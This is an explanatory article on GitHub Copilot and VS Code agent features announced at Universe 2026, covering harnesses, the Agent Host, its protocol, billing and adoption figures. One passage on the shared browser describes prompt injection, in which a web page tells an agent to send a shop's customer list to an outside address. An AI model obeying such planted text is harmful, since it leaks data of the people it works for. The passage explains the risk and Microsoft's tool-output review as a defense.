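# GitHub Copilot and VS Code releases at GitHub Universe 2026

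## What GitHub and Microsoft published, and the terms needed to read it

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is Microsoft's free code editor, where programmers write, search, run and debug software. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where people store software projects and work on them together. Each project sits in a repository, a folder of files with the history of every change to them. GitHub Copilot is GitHub's AI coding assistant. GitHub introduced it in June 2021, using OpenAI's Codex model. *GitHub Updates Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' and Codespaces* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2021) still described it as a technical preview that October. Copilot now works inside VS Code, in a terminal program called Copilot CLI, in a desktop app, in the phone app GitHub Mobile and on github.com.

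GitHub scheduled Universe 2026, its yearly conference, for October 28 and 29, in San Francisco and online. On the first day, GitHub published a list of Copilot features for VS Code, and Microsoft published a review of the editor's past year. Most of what they described concerns agents, which are language models that use tools to work on a task over many steps.

### One failing test, from prompt to fix

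Suppose an online shop takes 10% off any order over $100. A test in the shop's code checks that a $200 order comes to $180, and the test fails. The developer opens the chat in VS Code and types "fix the failing discount test", which is the prompt.

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it relies on a surrounding program, called the harness, to open files and run tests. The harness sends the model the prompt along with standing instructions, some context about the project and a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running terminal commands. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured request, in this case to run the shop's tests. The harness runs the command, or first asks the developer for permission. It then adds the result (expected 180, got 200) to the conversation and calls the model again.

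The second reply is a call to read the file with the discount function, where someone has typed "less than" instead of "greater than". The third is a call to edit the file. The fourth is a call to run the test again, and this time it passes. The fifth is a sentence to the developer with no tool call, so the loop stops. One short prompt has led to five model calls, each of which includes the conversation so far, and this is a large part of why agents cost more to run than a chatbot that answers once.

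An agent is a model working in this kind of loop. A session is one continuing piece of agent work, including its conversation, plan and file changes. The developer can return to the shop session the next day and ask for a second test without explaining the discount again.

VS Code offers several harnesses. The default is the Copilot harness, which replaces the older Local harness. Developers can also pick the harness of Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The choice matters even when the model stays the same, because the harness determines which instructions and tools the model gets.

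A client is any program, such as VS Code or GitHub Mobile, from which a person starts, watches or steers a session. The harness can run outside the client. Much of the engineering behind the Universe features goes into separating the two. A separate process called the Agent Host owns the sessions, and clients connect to it.

If the developer keeps working in the same project while the agent edits the discount function, their changes could collide. Git, the program that tracks a repository's history, can keep the changes separate by creating a worktree, which is a second working copy of the repository in its own folder. The agent edits and tests in the worktree, and the developer later merges the result or discards it.

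An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for describing tools and calling them. For example, the correct discount might be in a customer's complaint in the company's issue tracker. An MCP server for the tracker would add "look up an issue" to the list of tools the harness sends to the model, so the agent could read the complaint. The server can run on the developer's own machine or at a web address.

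### The two posts and version 1.144

*GitHub Copilot in VS Code, Universe releases* (GitHub, 2026) lists twelve features. It is an entry in GitHub's changelog, the public log of changes to its products. Each feature has a heading and a few sentences, plus any command or setting needed to use it. GitHub said the features give developers more choice in which models they use, where their agents run, and how they stay involved. A second entry published the same day, *GitHub Copilot app, Universe releases* (GitHub, 2026), covers the desktop app, which also gained computer use.

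Microsoft's *VS Code Wrapped* (2026), by Hailey Victory, looks back over a year in seven sections: long-running agents, the choice of agent, the choice of model, parallel work, customization, work outside the chat, and the editor itself. Victory opens with the post's premise, that working with agents "has become the new normal" since Universe in October 2025. She supports it with an imagined working day in which Copilot builds a feature, an agent in the Claude harness looks into a bug, and the developer checks the running app in a browser that the agent can also control. The example shows what the product is for, but it isn't evidence of how many people work that way.

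Both posts rely on VS Code 1.144, which Microsoft released the same day. Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces its release notes, which are much longer than either post and give the settings, limits and exceptions. The notes also cover important features that GitHub's twelve headings don't include, such as Copilot Fusion and assisted permissions. Copilot Fusion is an option that chooses a model for each request or coordinates several. Assisted permissions uses a model to assess the risk of each tool call and approve the low-risk ones.

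Some of the changes on GitHub's list had shipped earlier. GitHub wrote that the Copilot harness "is now the default", but Microsoft had made it the default a week earlier in version 1.143, which also introduced model comparison. The changelog entry is better read as a collection of recent work, timed for the conference, than as a single release. GitHub does not appear to have added another VS Code entry on October 30, and Microsoft's *VS Code Blog* (2026) lists no post between October 28 and November 4, when version 1.145 came out.

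All of these documents come from the companies that make and sell Copilot. They are good evidence of what a feature is meant to do and which settings control it, but much weaker evidence of how well it works. Gregor Suttie, a developer in Scotland who holds Microsoft's "Most Valuable Professional" award for its Azure cloud service, wrote an early outside review. *GitHub Copilot in VS Code at Universe 2026* (Suttie, 2026) compares the changelog with the release notes and the documentation and identifies places where they do not match. Suttie had not tried all of the features, though, so the post is more useful for checking the documents than for judging how well the features work.

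### Labels and weekly releases

Microsoft and GitHub label features by their stage of development. "Experimental" features are the least finished and may still change a good deal or disappear. "Preview" features, which GitHub calls "public preview", are open for wider use but still in development. "Generally available" means that the company considers a feature ready for ordinary work. Copilot Fusion and assisted permissions both became generally available in version 1.144. "Deprecated" marks features due for removal. Microsoft now applies this label to the Local harness, which it will remove in February 2027, according to a banner on the page for Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.149*.

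Experimental features are often off by default, but some are on. Computer use, which lets an agent operate desktop apps, is experimental and off by default. The controls for keeping or undoing an agent's edits are also experimental, but according to Microsoft's release notes they are on by default in the editor window. Several preview features are on by default too, including model comparison and connectors to outside services such as Slack. A team that wants to avoid unfinished features therefore has to check settings as well as labels.

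The default can also depend on the build. Microsoft offers VS Code in a Stable build for general use and an Insiders build that gets changes earlier. When version 1.144 came out, for instance, dragging a conversation from one session to another was enabled by default in Insiders but not in Stable.

In October 2025, GitHub (2025) still referred to "the monthly Stable build" in its post on that year's Copilot upgrades for VS Code. By the following spring, Stable releases were weekly, as GitHub (2026) noted in *GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code, April releases*. Versions 1.143 to 1.148 came out on six consecutive Wednesdays, from October 21 to November 25, 2026.

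A description of a feature can therefore go out of date within days, so any statement about a default or a limit needs a version number. When model comparison arrived in 1.143, developers had to enable it in the settings, and it worked only in a repository with at least one commit (a saved set of changes) and a link to a remote copy. A week later, Microsoft had turned it on by default for eligible new sessions and dropped both repository requirements.

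### Plans and AI credits

GitHub sells Copilot in five paid plans: Pro, Pro+ and Max for individuals, and Business and Enterprise for organizations. The plan affects which models a developer can choose. In September, GitHub made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 available on all five (GitHub, 2026, *Claude Sonnet 5.5 in GitHub Copilot*). In November, it added the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 to every paid plan except Pro (GitHub, 2026, *GitHub Copilot weekly releases*). Business and Enterprise users get Fable 5.2 only after an administrator turns on a policy that is off by default.

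On Business and Enterprise plans, administrators also control access to two Universe features, the connectors and the new customization marketplace, through a single policy named "Editor preview features". Developers whose administrator has not enabled it will not have either feature, regardless of the default given in the release notes. In August, GitHub (2026) announced in *Upcoming changes to GitHub Copilot policies and billing* that it would merge the policies for Copilot's cloud agent and its chat on github.com and GitHub Mobile into one. The notice also covered the reopening of Business and Enterprise sign-ups, along with changes to billing.

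Since June 1, 2026, GitHub has charged for Copilot by use, measured in AI credits. Each plan includes a monthly amount of usage, and customers who run out can set a budget for more and pay at the end of the month, according to the GitHub notice in Releasebot's *GitHub Updates & Release Notes*. The price of a request depends on the model. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, GitHub charges the provider's list price.

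Under this system, a feature that comes with every plan can still be expensive to use, because the bill depends on how many model calls the feature makes. The discount test took five calls to one model. If the developer had given the same task to three models in a comparison, they would have paid for three loops, plus another model's work if they had asked for a judge. With Copilot Fusion, GitHub bills for each model that takes part. Image generation uses credits in addition to those for the conversation.

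### The twelve features

The table follows the order of GitHub's changelog entry. A dash means that Microsoft's notes for version 1.144 don't label the feature or don't tie it to a particular plan. In the third column, the Agents window is the part of VS Code for managing sessions across projects. SSH and dev tunnels are ways of connecting to another computer, and a Dev Container is a packaged development environment that keeps a project's tools separate from the rest of the machine.

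| Feature | Label | Where it works | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud sessions that continue across clients | — (experimental in the notes for 1.145) | GitHub's infrastructure, reached from VS Code, the Copilot app, GitHub Mobile, github.com or Copilot CLI | Any paid plan, subject to the organization's policies |
| Agent Host, which keeps sessions going after a window closes | — | The developer's computer, or a remote machine over SSH or a dev tunnel | — |
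| One live session in both the editor and the Agents window | — | VS Code, with the Copilot harness | — |
| Control of an agent on one's own machine from a phone | No label in GitHub's changelog; preview in Microsoft's documentation | GitHub Mobile, while the machine and its Agent Host are running | — |
| Copilot harness as the default | — | New sessions in the editor and the Agents window | — |
| Copilot CLI installed along with VS Code | — | Windows, macOS, Linux | — |
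| Comparison of models and harnesses | Preview | Agents window, but not in Dev Containers | — |
| Computer use | Experimental in Microsoft's release notes; public preview in GitHub's documentation | macOS and Windows, in Copilot harness sessions on the developer's own machine | — |
| Custom clients through the Agent Host Protocol | Version 1.0 of the protocol | Any program that uses the protocol | — |
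| Customization marketplace | Preview | VS Code; GitHub's own feed is not available in Local harness sessions | On Business and Enterprise, an administrator must allow preview features |
| Plugin and marketplace controls | — | Settings for administrators | Business and Enterprise |
| Copilot connectors | Preview | Copilot harness only | All plans; on Business and Enterprise, an administrator must allow preview features |

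GitHub's and Microsoft's labels differ in three rows of the table. Suttie noticed the difference for computer use. It may be partly a matter of vocabulary, because Microsoft separates "experimental" from "preview" and GitHub's "public preview" could cover either. That explanation fits cloud sessions less well. Microsoft gave them no label in the notes for 1.144, then called them experimental a week later in the notes for 1.145, in a passage about organizations that require a sandbox for terminal commands. A missing label is therefore poor evidence that a feature is finished.

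Phone control is the least documented of the three. GitHub's instructions require starting the Agent Host with the `--github-environment` option, which Suttie could not find in Microsoft's release notes or Agent Host documentation. The Agent Host documentation did list "GitHub Environments" as a preview feature, with the same warning that the host must stay running.

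## How VS Code changed between October 2025 and October 2026

### Universe 2025 and version 1.106

VS Code already had agents when GitHub held Universe in October 2025, but developers had few ways to direct or track them. GitHub announced several additions that week, all in the Insiders build. Copilot Pro+ subscribers could use OpenAI's Codex inside the editor. The Agent Sessions view put local and cloud sessions in one list. Plan Mode had the agent study the code and write a step-by-step plan before changing anything.

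The fourth addition was subagents, which let the main agent hand a task such as a search to a second agent. The second agent works in its own conversation and returns only its answer. If the main agent itself reads thirty files to find where the shop calculates tax, it may resend all thirty with every later model call. Handing off the search keeps the main conversation short, so the developer pays for less repeated text.

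The Stable build followed two weeks later, on November 12. Microsoft's *October 2025 (version 1.106)* (2025) gave the name Agent HQ to the single view of all sessions and turned it on by default. The plan agent now asked clarifying questions and waited for the developer to approve its plan before Copilot carried it out in the editor or in the cloud. Developers could also start or resume a Copilot CLI session from the editor.

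Agent HQ was more a shared list of sessions than a shared system. By default it grouped sessions by the program they came from, and Microsoft said some functions did not yet work in the combined list. Local sessions also depended on the editor staying open. Agent sessions used to stop as soon as the developer closed the client, according to Microsoft's recap at the start of the 1.144 release notes, which a Windows forum reposted as *Visual Studio Code version 1.144 release available*.

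### The year's releases

VS Code went through 38 more versions before Universe 2026. Most brought small changes, but several let developers do new things with agents.

On February 4, 2026, GitHub (2026) announced a public preview of support for Anthropic's Claude agent. Copilot subscribers could already choose Claude models, but those models ran in Copilot's harness. The preview let a developer give the discount bug to Anthropic's own harness and still use the Claude models included in their Copilot subscription.

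A month later, VS Code gave developers more control over long sessions. A model can take in only so much text at once, so a harness eventually has to replace the older part of a conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary may lose something important. In version 1.110, which GitHub (2026) described on March 6, developers could type `/compact` to start compaction and say what to keep or forget. The same version could credit AI as a co-author of commits that contained AI-generated code, the kind of label that researchers rely on when they count agents' work.

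VS Code moved to weekly releases in March and introduced a preview of Autopilot. According to GitHub (2026), an agent in this mode approves its own actions, retries after errors and keeps working until the task is complete. Earlier versions let developers approve particular tools and commands in advance, but an unexpected request could still leave an agent waiting for an answer. The first Agents app followed in April. By late July its successor, the Agents window, was in public preview, and developers could give a session its own worktree whichever harness they chose (GitHub, 2026).

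The switch to usage-based billing made the cost of a session matter much more, and the June releases showed that cost in more detail. Developers could already see the credits used by a single request. GitHub (2026) added a total for the whole session and a separate figure for each subagent, so a developer could see when a request that looked cheap had started an expensive search.

In August, Microsoft extended the Agent Host, the process that keeps a session running after its window closes. GitHub (2026) also introduced the `/btw` command, which opens a side conversation while the main one continues. A developer can use it to ask, for example, why the agent chose one function over another. On October 21, the Copilot harness became the default.

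Many of these changes gave developers one less reason to watch their agents. For example, Autopilot removed the permission prompts, and the Agent Host removed the need to keep a window open. This helps people who want to leave agents alone for long periods, but surveys from 2026 suggest that many developers don't want to do that.

### A shared browser, canvases and the editor itself

Of the editor and chat changes Microsoft covers in *VS Code Wrapped*, the built-in browser has the clearest effect on agents. The developer and the agent can both see and control it.

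In the discount example, a passing test confirmed that the agent's fix worked. But many faults in a web shop don't show up in tests, such as a correct total hidden behind a button. With a browser, the agent can open the running shop, put $200 of goods in the basket, read the total and go back to the code if it is wrong, instead of relying on the developer to check the page and describe the problem. The developer sees the same page and can take over, for instance to log in. Microsoft built this up over several months, with browser debugging among the March releases and further browser changes listed by GitHub in July and August.

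A browser also exposes the agent to text written by strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, a web page could include a line telling the agent to send the shop's customer list to some address, and the model might do it. Microsoft had already added a partial defense in version 1.106, which lets developers review the output of certain tools before the model uses it. This covers the tool that fetches web pages and any MCP tools labeled as dealing with the outside world. But checking each page by hand reduces the time saved, which is the main reason to give an agent a browser.

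Canvases are newer. In AI products, a canvas is usually a panel beside the conversation that holds something the person and the model can both work on, such as a document or a diagram. Canvases were in preview in Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.142*, released on October 14. Version 1.145 brought them to agent sessions on remote machines on November 4, according to Releasebot. It also let developers preview an app that a remote agent was building. So at the time of Universe, developers using remote agents did not yet have all the visual tools.

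Since the spring, developers have been able to add pictures and video to the chat, so they can share a screenshot of a broken page instead of describing it. Agents can now also generate images, such as placeholder photos for products the shop hasn't photographed yet.

*VS Code Wrapped* also covers an editor for Markdown, the plain-text format that programmers use for documentation. A # marks a heading, and asterisks mark bold text. Markdown has become more important with agents because their standing instructions are written in it, in files with names such as AGENTS.md. A developer who works mainly through agents may well spend more of the day writing Markdown than code.

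Inline suggestions, the oldest part of Copilot, offer code as the developer types, without an agent loop. The developer accepts or ignores them. Since version 1.110, Copilot has been able to suggest an edit anywhere in the open file, so changing a discount rate at the top may prompt a matching suggestion 300 lines down. Two days before Universe, Ben Steenhoek and Ulugbek Abdullaev wrote on Microsoft's blog about an eagerness setting, which adjusts how readily Copilot makes suggestions. No single level suits everyone, because more frequent suggestions save more typing when they are right but also interrupt the developer more often when they are wrong.

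The interface changed in stages. Version 1.106 brought new icons and a preview of a lighter inline chat, which takes one prompt, edits one file and passes anything bigger to the main chat. In July, GitHub described a new layout for the Agents window, meant for people who mostly read code written by an agent. Files open next to the conversation under a shared row of tabs, and each changed file shows how many lines the agent added and deleted. In August, developers gained the option to keep several chats visible side by side.

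### What the 40% figure counts

Microsoft calls work with agents "the new normal" in *VS Code Wrapped* but gives no data for the claim. GitHub published a relevant number the same day in *Octoverse* (2026), its annual report on activity on the site. The headline of Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, restates that number as "agents start 40% of pull requests". A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project, which other people can discuss before someone merges it.

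EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft. That came to 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March, when the share was 17%. Because the 40% figure covers only September, after a steep rise, the average for the year must be lower.

GitHub counts a pull request as started by an agent if a detectable agent wrote the first draft, even if a person then rewrote most of it. A pull request with one changed line counts as much as one with thousands. According to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, the figure doesn't measure the share of code that agents write, and GitHub calls it a floor because it misses agents that leave no trace. It also doesn't show how many of the 110 million pull requests were any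 good or how many were merged.

The agents' 40% share of pull requests doesn't show what share of developers use agents. One person with an automated setup can open hundreds of pull requests in a week, while a colleague who works by hand opens three. If heavy users of agents open far more than other people, a minority of developers could account for most of the 40%.

If 110 million was a little over 40% of the total, GitHub received up to roughly 275 million pull requests in September. The March figures imply about 18 million from agents in a total of just over 100 million. Pull requests with no detected agent therefore also grew, from around 90 million to perhaps 165 million, so agents didn't simply take over a fixed amount of work. Either people were also opening many more pull requests, or a good part of the growth came from agents that GitHub didn't detect.

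According to the report, developers and agents made 34.3 billion commits from October 2025 through September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before, and merged 1.3 billion pull requests. GitHub's engineering team separately counted 7.38 billion commits in September alone, more than five times the number a year earlier. GitHub says activity picked up around June, as models and agent tools improved and more agents ran in the cloud, but it doesn't attribute the rise to any one cause. It is now rebuilding its Git infrastructure to handle people and agents working at the same time.

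More activity doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Jay Parikh, who runs Microsoft's CoreAI division, said at Universe that "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters", and the Octoverse numbers don't measure completed work. In the Octoverse data, about 87% of agent-started pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others, so reviewers of agents' work may have more to read.

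GitHub also found that new repositories with a configuration file for agents averaged eight times as many commits as those without one, which it calls a correlation. People who set up agents are probably more active to begin with, and serious projects are more likely than weekend experiments to have such a file.

### Counts from outside GitHub

The tracker *Agent Trends* checks public repositories every day for marks left by agents, since outsiders can't see private ones. It put the share of pull requests with such marks at 32.5% in late September and 21% on October 31. A drop of a third in five weeks is more likely to come from the measurement than from developers giving up on agents. The tracker estimates its counts for agents that sign their work through the developer's account, and those estimates can vary by 30% to 40% from one run to the next. Both readings are below GitHub's figure,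 but GitHub can also see private repositories and has better means of detection.

*Agent Trends* counted about 1.6 million pull requests from Claude Code and 12,966 from Copilot's agent in the week to October 25. This undercounts Copilot, because the figure includes only the agent that works under its own GitHub account, and agents in VS Code normally work under the developer's name. Still, the rise of agents on GitHub is clearly not the same as the rise of Copilot, and the 40% figure is poor evidence of how people use VS Code.

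The share is far lower in established open-source projects that other software depends on. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) scanned the repositories behind the most widely used packages for commits with explicit signs of AI, such as an AI listed as co-author. Such signs appeared in 0.48% of commits in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026. An earlier analysis of fifteen large projects by the research firm RedMonk found less than 1% for the first half of 2026.

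Nesbitt reran RedMonk's method to see why the two results differed, and found that the choice of projects mattered much more than the method of detection. Changing the set of projects added three percentage points, while looking for more kinds of signs added about half a point. Ten repositories accounted for 40.8% of marked commits, and more than half of the active repositories had none.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 40% figure, because Nesbitt counted commits instead of pull requests and could only find declared AI use. The scan also ended in July, before the September peak, and the maintainers of critical packages have good reason to be careful about what they accept. *Agentic Much* (2026) estimated that 22.2% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026, but it counted a project with a few traces of an agent the same as one that agents write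 almost entirely.

### What developers report

Surveys give a better idea of what is normal because they count people. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. Ninety percent used agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells AI tools, as well as editors that compete with VS Code, so it benefits if agents seem indispensable. However, it set quotas by region and weighted the answers to reduce the influence of its own customers.

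Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found a lower share when it polled 1,100 developers and other professionals in April. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reported that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the 2025 survey, and 37% used them daily, up from 14%. The inclusion of executives, students and researchers doesn't explain the gap with the JetBrains survey, since 59% of full-stack developers also used agents. The JetBrains survey's later date may explain some of the gap, but differences in who answered and what they considered an agent probably explain more.

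Stack Overflow's annual survey, with 30,903 responses, falls between the two. About two-thirds of the AI users in it worked with coding agents, according to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Our World in Data cautions that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. It also notes that the question about AI use changed in 2026, so comparisons with earlier years are unreliable.

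All three surveys support a modest version of Microsoft's claim. Most respondents used agents by mid-2026, while most had not a year earlier. There is much less evidence for a stronger version, in which agents do most of the work and developers coordinate them.

JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) found that agents wrote about 47% of the average developer's code without help, by the developers' own estimates. These estimates are rough. Developers chose from ranges and JetBrains used the midpoints, so the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%. Only about 22% of developers left over 80% of their code to agents. That share was 32% to 35% in China, Japan and South Korea, and about 16% in Europe and the UK.

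*VS Code Wrapped* describes an imagined day with several agents working on different problems, which was not typical in the spring. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 69% of respondents used a single agent, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Those who used several agents tended to use them every day, so the post describes a real group of enthusiasts. That group may have grown a good deal since then, as the poll predates the surge GitHub saw from June onward.

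In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 48% said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and just under 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Most AI users had it write code in areas they already knew (67%) or debug (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot the systems that customers rely on. The shared browser and the clearer view of changes are probably more useful to developers like these than Autopilot, because they make an agent's work easier to check.

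None of the surveys measures agent use in VS Code, and their figures for Copilot differ. In the JetBrains survey, the share of developers using Copilot at work fell from 29% to 21% in a year, while Claude Code rose from 18% to 39% between January and the summer. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, the two are much closer, at 59% for Copilot and 66% for Claude Code among people who use agents. Claude Code leads in both, which helps to explain why Microsoft now lets developers run the Claude and Codex harnesses inside VS Code, so that those who prefer a rival's agent can keep using Microsoft's editor.

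## The Agent Host: sessions that continue after a window closes

Two months before Universe, *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions* (Lourens, Peet and Murtaugh, 2026) explained on Microsoft's blog how the Agent Host keeps a session running after its window closes, and what it replaces.

### From the editor window to a separate process

VS Code consists of several processes, or running programs. One of them, the extension host, runs the extensions that people install to add languages and tools. Each editor window has its own extension host, which keeps a faulty extension from freezing the editor.

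Microsoft originally ran the agent's harness in the extension host as well. In the discount example, the harness that ran the test and edited the file belonged to the shop's window, so closing that window stopped the harness, even halfway through a fix. A developer with three projects open also had three copies of the agent software loaded, and a busy extension could delay the agent running in the same host.

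In late 2025, Microsoft let agents keep running in the background after a developer closed the chat, but the VS Code window still had to stay open. Lourens and colleagues wanted a session to continue even after the developer closed the folder it started in. They also wanted VS Code to use the Copilot SDK, the software kit that Copilot CLI and the desktop app are built on. Adopting the SDK required reworking the agent harness, so they moved it out of the VS Code window at the same time.

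All the VS Code windows on a machine now connect to one Agent Host. It holds the state of every session, runs the harnesses, and can edit files and run terminal commands with no window open. Each harness keeps its own loop and tools. An adapter inside the host translates the harness's events into a common description of a session, so a window can display a Claude session without code for Anthropic's SDK.

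Agents still need an open window to use tools supplied by extensions, which run in the extension host. Suppose the shop's developer has an extension that lets an agent query the product database. The Agent Host adds this tool to the model's list but sends each call to the window where the extension is running. After the developer closes that window, the agent can still edit files and run tests, but it can't query the database.

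According to VS Code's *Agent Host architecture*, sessions in the Local harness and sessions that began under the earlier design still run entirely in the old way, and closing the window stops them.

### Closing, quitting, disconnecting and restarting

VS Code manages the Agent Host on the developer's own computer. If the developer closes the shop's folder while the agent is working, the agent carries on, and its progress is there when the developer reopens the folder. Quitting VS Code stops the host. On Windows and Linux, closing the last window normally quits VS Code, so a developer with only one window open can keep the agent running by closing the folder but not the window.

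The host can also run as a server on another machine. VS Code on the laptop is then only a client, so quitting it closes the connection while the work continues. GitHub (2026) already listed these remote agents as a preview in early June.

If a developer's laptop loses its network connection, a host running on the laptop can still communicate with the windows there, but the model usually runs in a data center, so the agent can't make its next model call. An agent on a remote machine can still reach its model through that machine's own connection, and the laptop catches up when it reconnects.

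| What happens | Host on the developer's own computer | Host on a remote machine, over SSH or a dev tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| The developer closes the folder but leaves VS Code running | Work continues | Work continues |
| The developer quits VS Code | The host and its work stop | Work continues without that client |
| The developer's computer loses its network connection | The session stays open, but the agent can't reach a cloud model | Work continues, and the client catches up when it reconnects |
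| The developer's computer goes to sleep | Work pauses | Work continues |
| The developer's computer restarts | The host and its work stop | Work continues |
| The remote machine restarts | No effect | The host and its work stop; someone must make sure the host, and any tunnel, is running again |
| The tunnel stops but the remote host keeps running | No effect | Work continues, but clients can't connect through the tunnel |

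An agent can keep working after the client disconnects only as long as it needs nothing from that client. If a command requires a person's approval, the agent can't get it while nobody is connected. A developer who leaves a remote agent running overnight with strict permissions may find in the morning that it stopped at the first approval prompt, five minutes after they left.

VS Code can show a saved transcript from a host that is offline, so a visible conversation doesn't mean the agent is still working. The developer has to reconnect before sending a message, and the agent's work does not continue while the host is stopped.

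### Suttie's lost session

On the night before the Universe announcements, Suttie had an agent rewriting a set of modules in Bicep, Microsoft's language for describing resources in its Azure cloud. Halfway through, the laptop restarted to install an update. The files survived, but the conversation was lost, along with the agent's plan and its record of the three things it had already checked. Suttie started again the next morning.

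Suttie concludes that the Agent Host would not have prevented this, because a restart closes VS Code and the local host with it. That is correct for the work in progress, since no process on a laptop survives a restart, but less certain for the conversation, which a program can save to disk and load again. According to VS Code's guide to managing sessions, when a developer combines several harnesses in one session, each chat keeps its harness, model and permission settings after VS Code restarts. This suggests that the chats themselves are also saved.

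In August, GitHub (2026) also announced that Copilot CLI could restore sessions that had not exited cleanly, even those interrupted partway through a turn. The Copilot harness in VS Code uses the same SDK and may recover similarly, but GitHub announced the feature only for the CLI.

It isn't clear which design failed that night. Suttie writes that Copilot sessions had belonged to their windows "until now", but Microsoft had enabled the Agent Host in the Stable build by late August. The Copilot harness, which runs on it, had been the default for six days. An up-to-date copy of VS Code would therefore have put a new session on the Agent Host, unless Suttie chose another harness. If the session was on the Agent Host, the lost conversation is slight evidence that recovery from a forced restart doesn't always work. If it was in the Local harness, the incident only illustrates the old problem of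 sessions depending on their windows.

For long jobs, Suttie suggests running the host on a virtual machine in Azure, a rented computer in Microsoft's data centers, and watching from the laptop. The restart would then have disconnected one client while the agent kept running. The developer has to pay for the virtual machine and set it up with the project, its tools and the right credentials. The virtual machine also needs updates, and restarting it would end the work, although the developer can usually choose when that happens.

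### Setting up a remote host

SSH is a standard way to log in to another computer over an encrypted connection. To use it, the developer starts a session in the Agents window, chooses SSH as the environment and enters an address such as `user@hostname`. VS Code installs its command-line program on the remote machine if necessary, and the developer picks a folder there. Connecting doesn't copy the project, so the code and tools must already be there. In VS Code's *Run and manage remote agent sessions*, Microsoft suggests first asking the agent which operating system and folder it is using, which catches a wrong choice before the agent edits anything.

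Many office and home computers don't accept SSH connections from outside. A dev tunnel lets a developer reach such a machine without SSH by passing the traffic through a Microsoft service, as VS Code's *Developing with Remote Tunnels* explains. The developer runs `code tunnel` on the host machine, signs in and leaves the command running. Tunnels also work with the browser version of the Agents window, which can't connect over SSH, so a developer can check a session from a computer that doesn't have VS Code.

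If the project uses a Dev Container, the Agent Host can run inside it, and the agent then uses the container's tools instead of the machine's. Since version 1.139, this has also worked on remote machines if Docker, the program that runs the containers, is installed there.

An experimental setting lets an agent send work to another machine. For example, an agent on a Mac could run the shop's tests on a connected Windows computer, or look for a machine with enough memory if the developer doesn't name one. The project must already be on the second machine. The remote agent sends its result back only if the prompt includes that instruction, and the Agents window that coordinates the work has to stay open.

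### How two windows show the same session

A developer who starts the discount fix in the editor can select "Open in Agents Window" and see the same session there. GitHub promises that the two views stay in sync. This works because both windows are clients of one host, and neither has its own copy of the session.

Without a common host, two programs with the same session open can overwrite each other's changes. VS Code still has to guard against this in some cases. When another application has a Codex session open, VS Code blocks new messages until the developer quits that application. It also asks before opening a Copilot CLI session that is still open in a terminal.

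The Agent Host Protocol (AHP) defines how clients and hosts exchange messages. *Building the Agent Host Protocol for sessions that continue across devices* (Peet and Lourens, 2026), published after the release of version 1.0, presents AHP as a way to keep sessions accessible across editors, apps, phones and the cloud. Microsoft's June drafts describe the exchange in more detail, though version 1.0 may differ in places.

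A client first sends the protocol versions it supports, a name for itself and, optionally, a list of sessions to follow. The host replies with the version to use, a sequence number and a snapshot of each session, according to Microsoft's *Getting Started*. After that, the host sends only changes, which AHP calls actions, and it puts them all in order. One action might add a line to the agent's reply, and another might record that the developer approved a command.

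The host and the clients use the same small function, called a reducer, to apply each action:

`new state = reducer(old state, action)`

The new state depends only on the old state and the action. If the editor and the Agents window start from the same snapshot and apply the same actions in the same order, they will show the same thing. Microsoft's *What is the Agent Host Protocol?* also describes how a client can respond to a click before the host has replied, which matters when the host is far away.

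Suppose the session has reached action 40 and the agent wants to run the shop's tests. The developer clicks "approve" in the editor, which shows the approval at once and sends it to the host. At almost the same moment, a colleague using the browser view cancels the task. The cancellation reaches the host first and becomes action 41, and the approval becomes action 42. Because the editor has already shown the approval, it goes back to action 40 and applies the cancellation and then the approval, so that it matches the browser. If the approval had arrived first, the tests might have started before the cancellation came through. AHP keeps the clients' records of events consistent, but it can't stop two people from giving conflicting instructions.

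The sequence numbers also help a client catch up after a lost connection. Microsoft's client libraries store the highest number they have received from each host. When a client reconnects, the host sends the actions the client missed or a new snapshot. The host sends images and long tool outputs separately, when a client requests them, so a phone or browser can show the latest message without downloading everything.

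A developer can reopen the same remote session in either the editor or the Agents window when using a supported tunnel connection. With SSH, Dev Containers and WSL (Linux running inside Windows), switching windows opens the right folder but doesn't continue the session. A developer who follows Suttie's advice and connects to a virtual machine over SSH will therefore have to return to the Agents window to continue the conversation.

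### The comparison with the Language Server Protocol

In *VS Code Wrapped*, Microsoft compares the Agent Host to a language server, a program that gives an editor features such as completing a half-typed name or jumping to where a function is defined. Each editor used to need its own code for each language it supported, so ten editors and twenty languages could require 200 integrations. Microsoft's Language Server Protocol (LSP) reduced this to one client for each editor and one server for each language, or 30 pieces.

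AHP also reduces work for people who build clients. Someone writing a new editor can support AHP once and display sessions from Copilot, Claude or any other harness that has an adapter. The harnesses still aren't interchangeable, because AHP doesn't standardize how an agent reasons, manages its context or calls tools.

An Agent Host is less like a language server in what it stores. A language server can work out most of what it needs from the project's files, and the editor holds the current text of any open file, so the editor can usually restart a crashed server with little harm. An Agent Host holds the authoritative record of a session, including plans and conclusions that may not be in any project file, so a crash can lose hours of work. It also serves several clients at once, while a language server normally serves one editor. And because it runs commands on the machine, an intruder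 could do much more damage.

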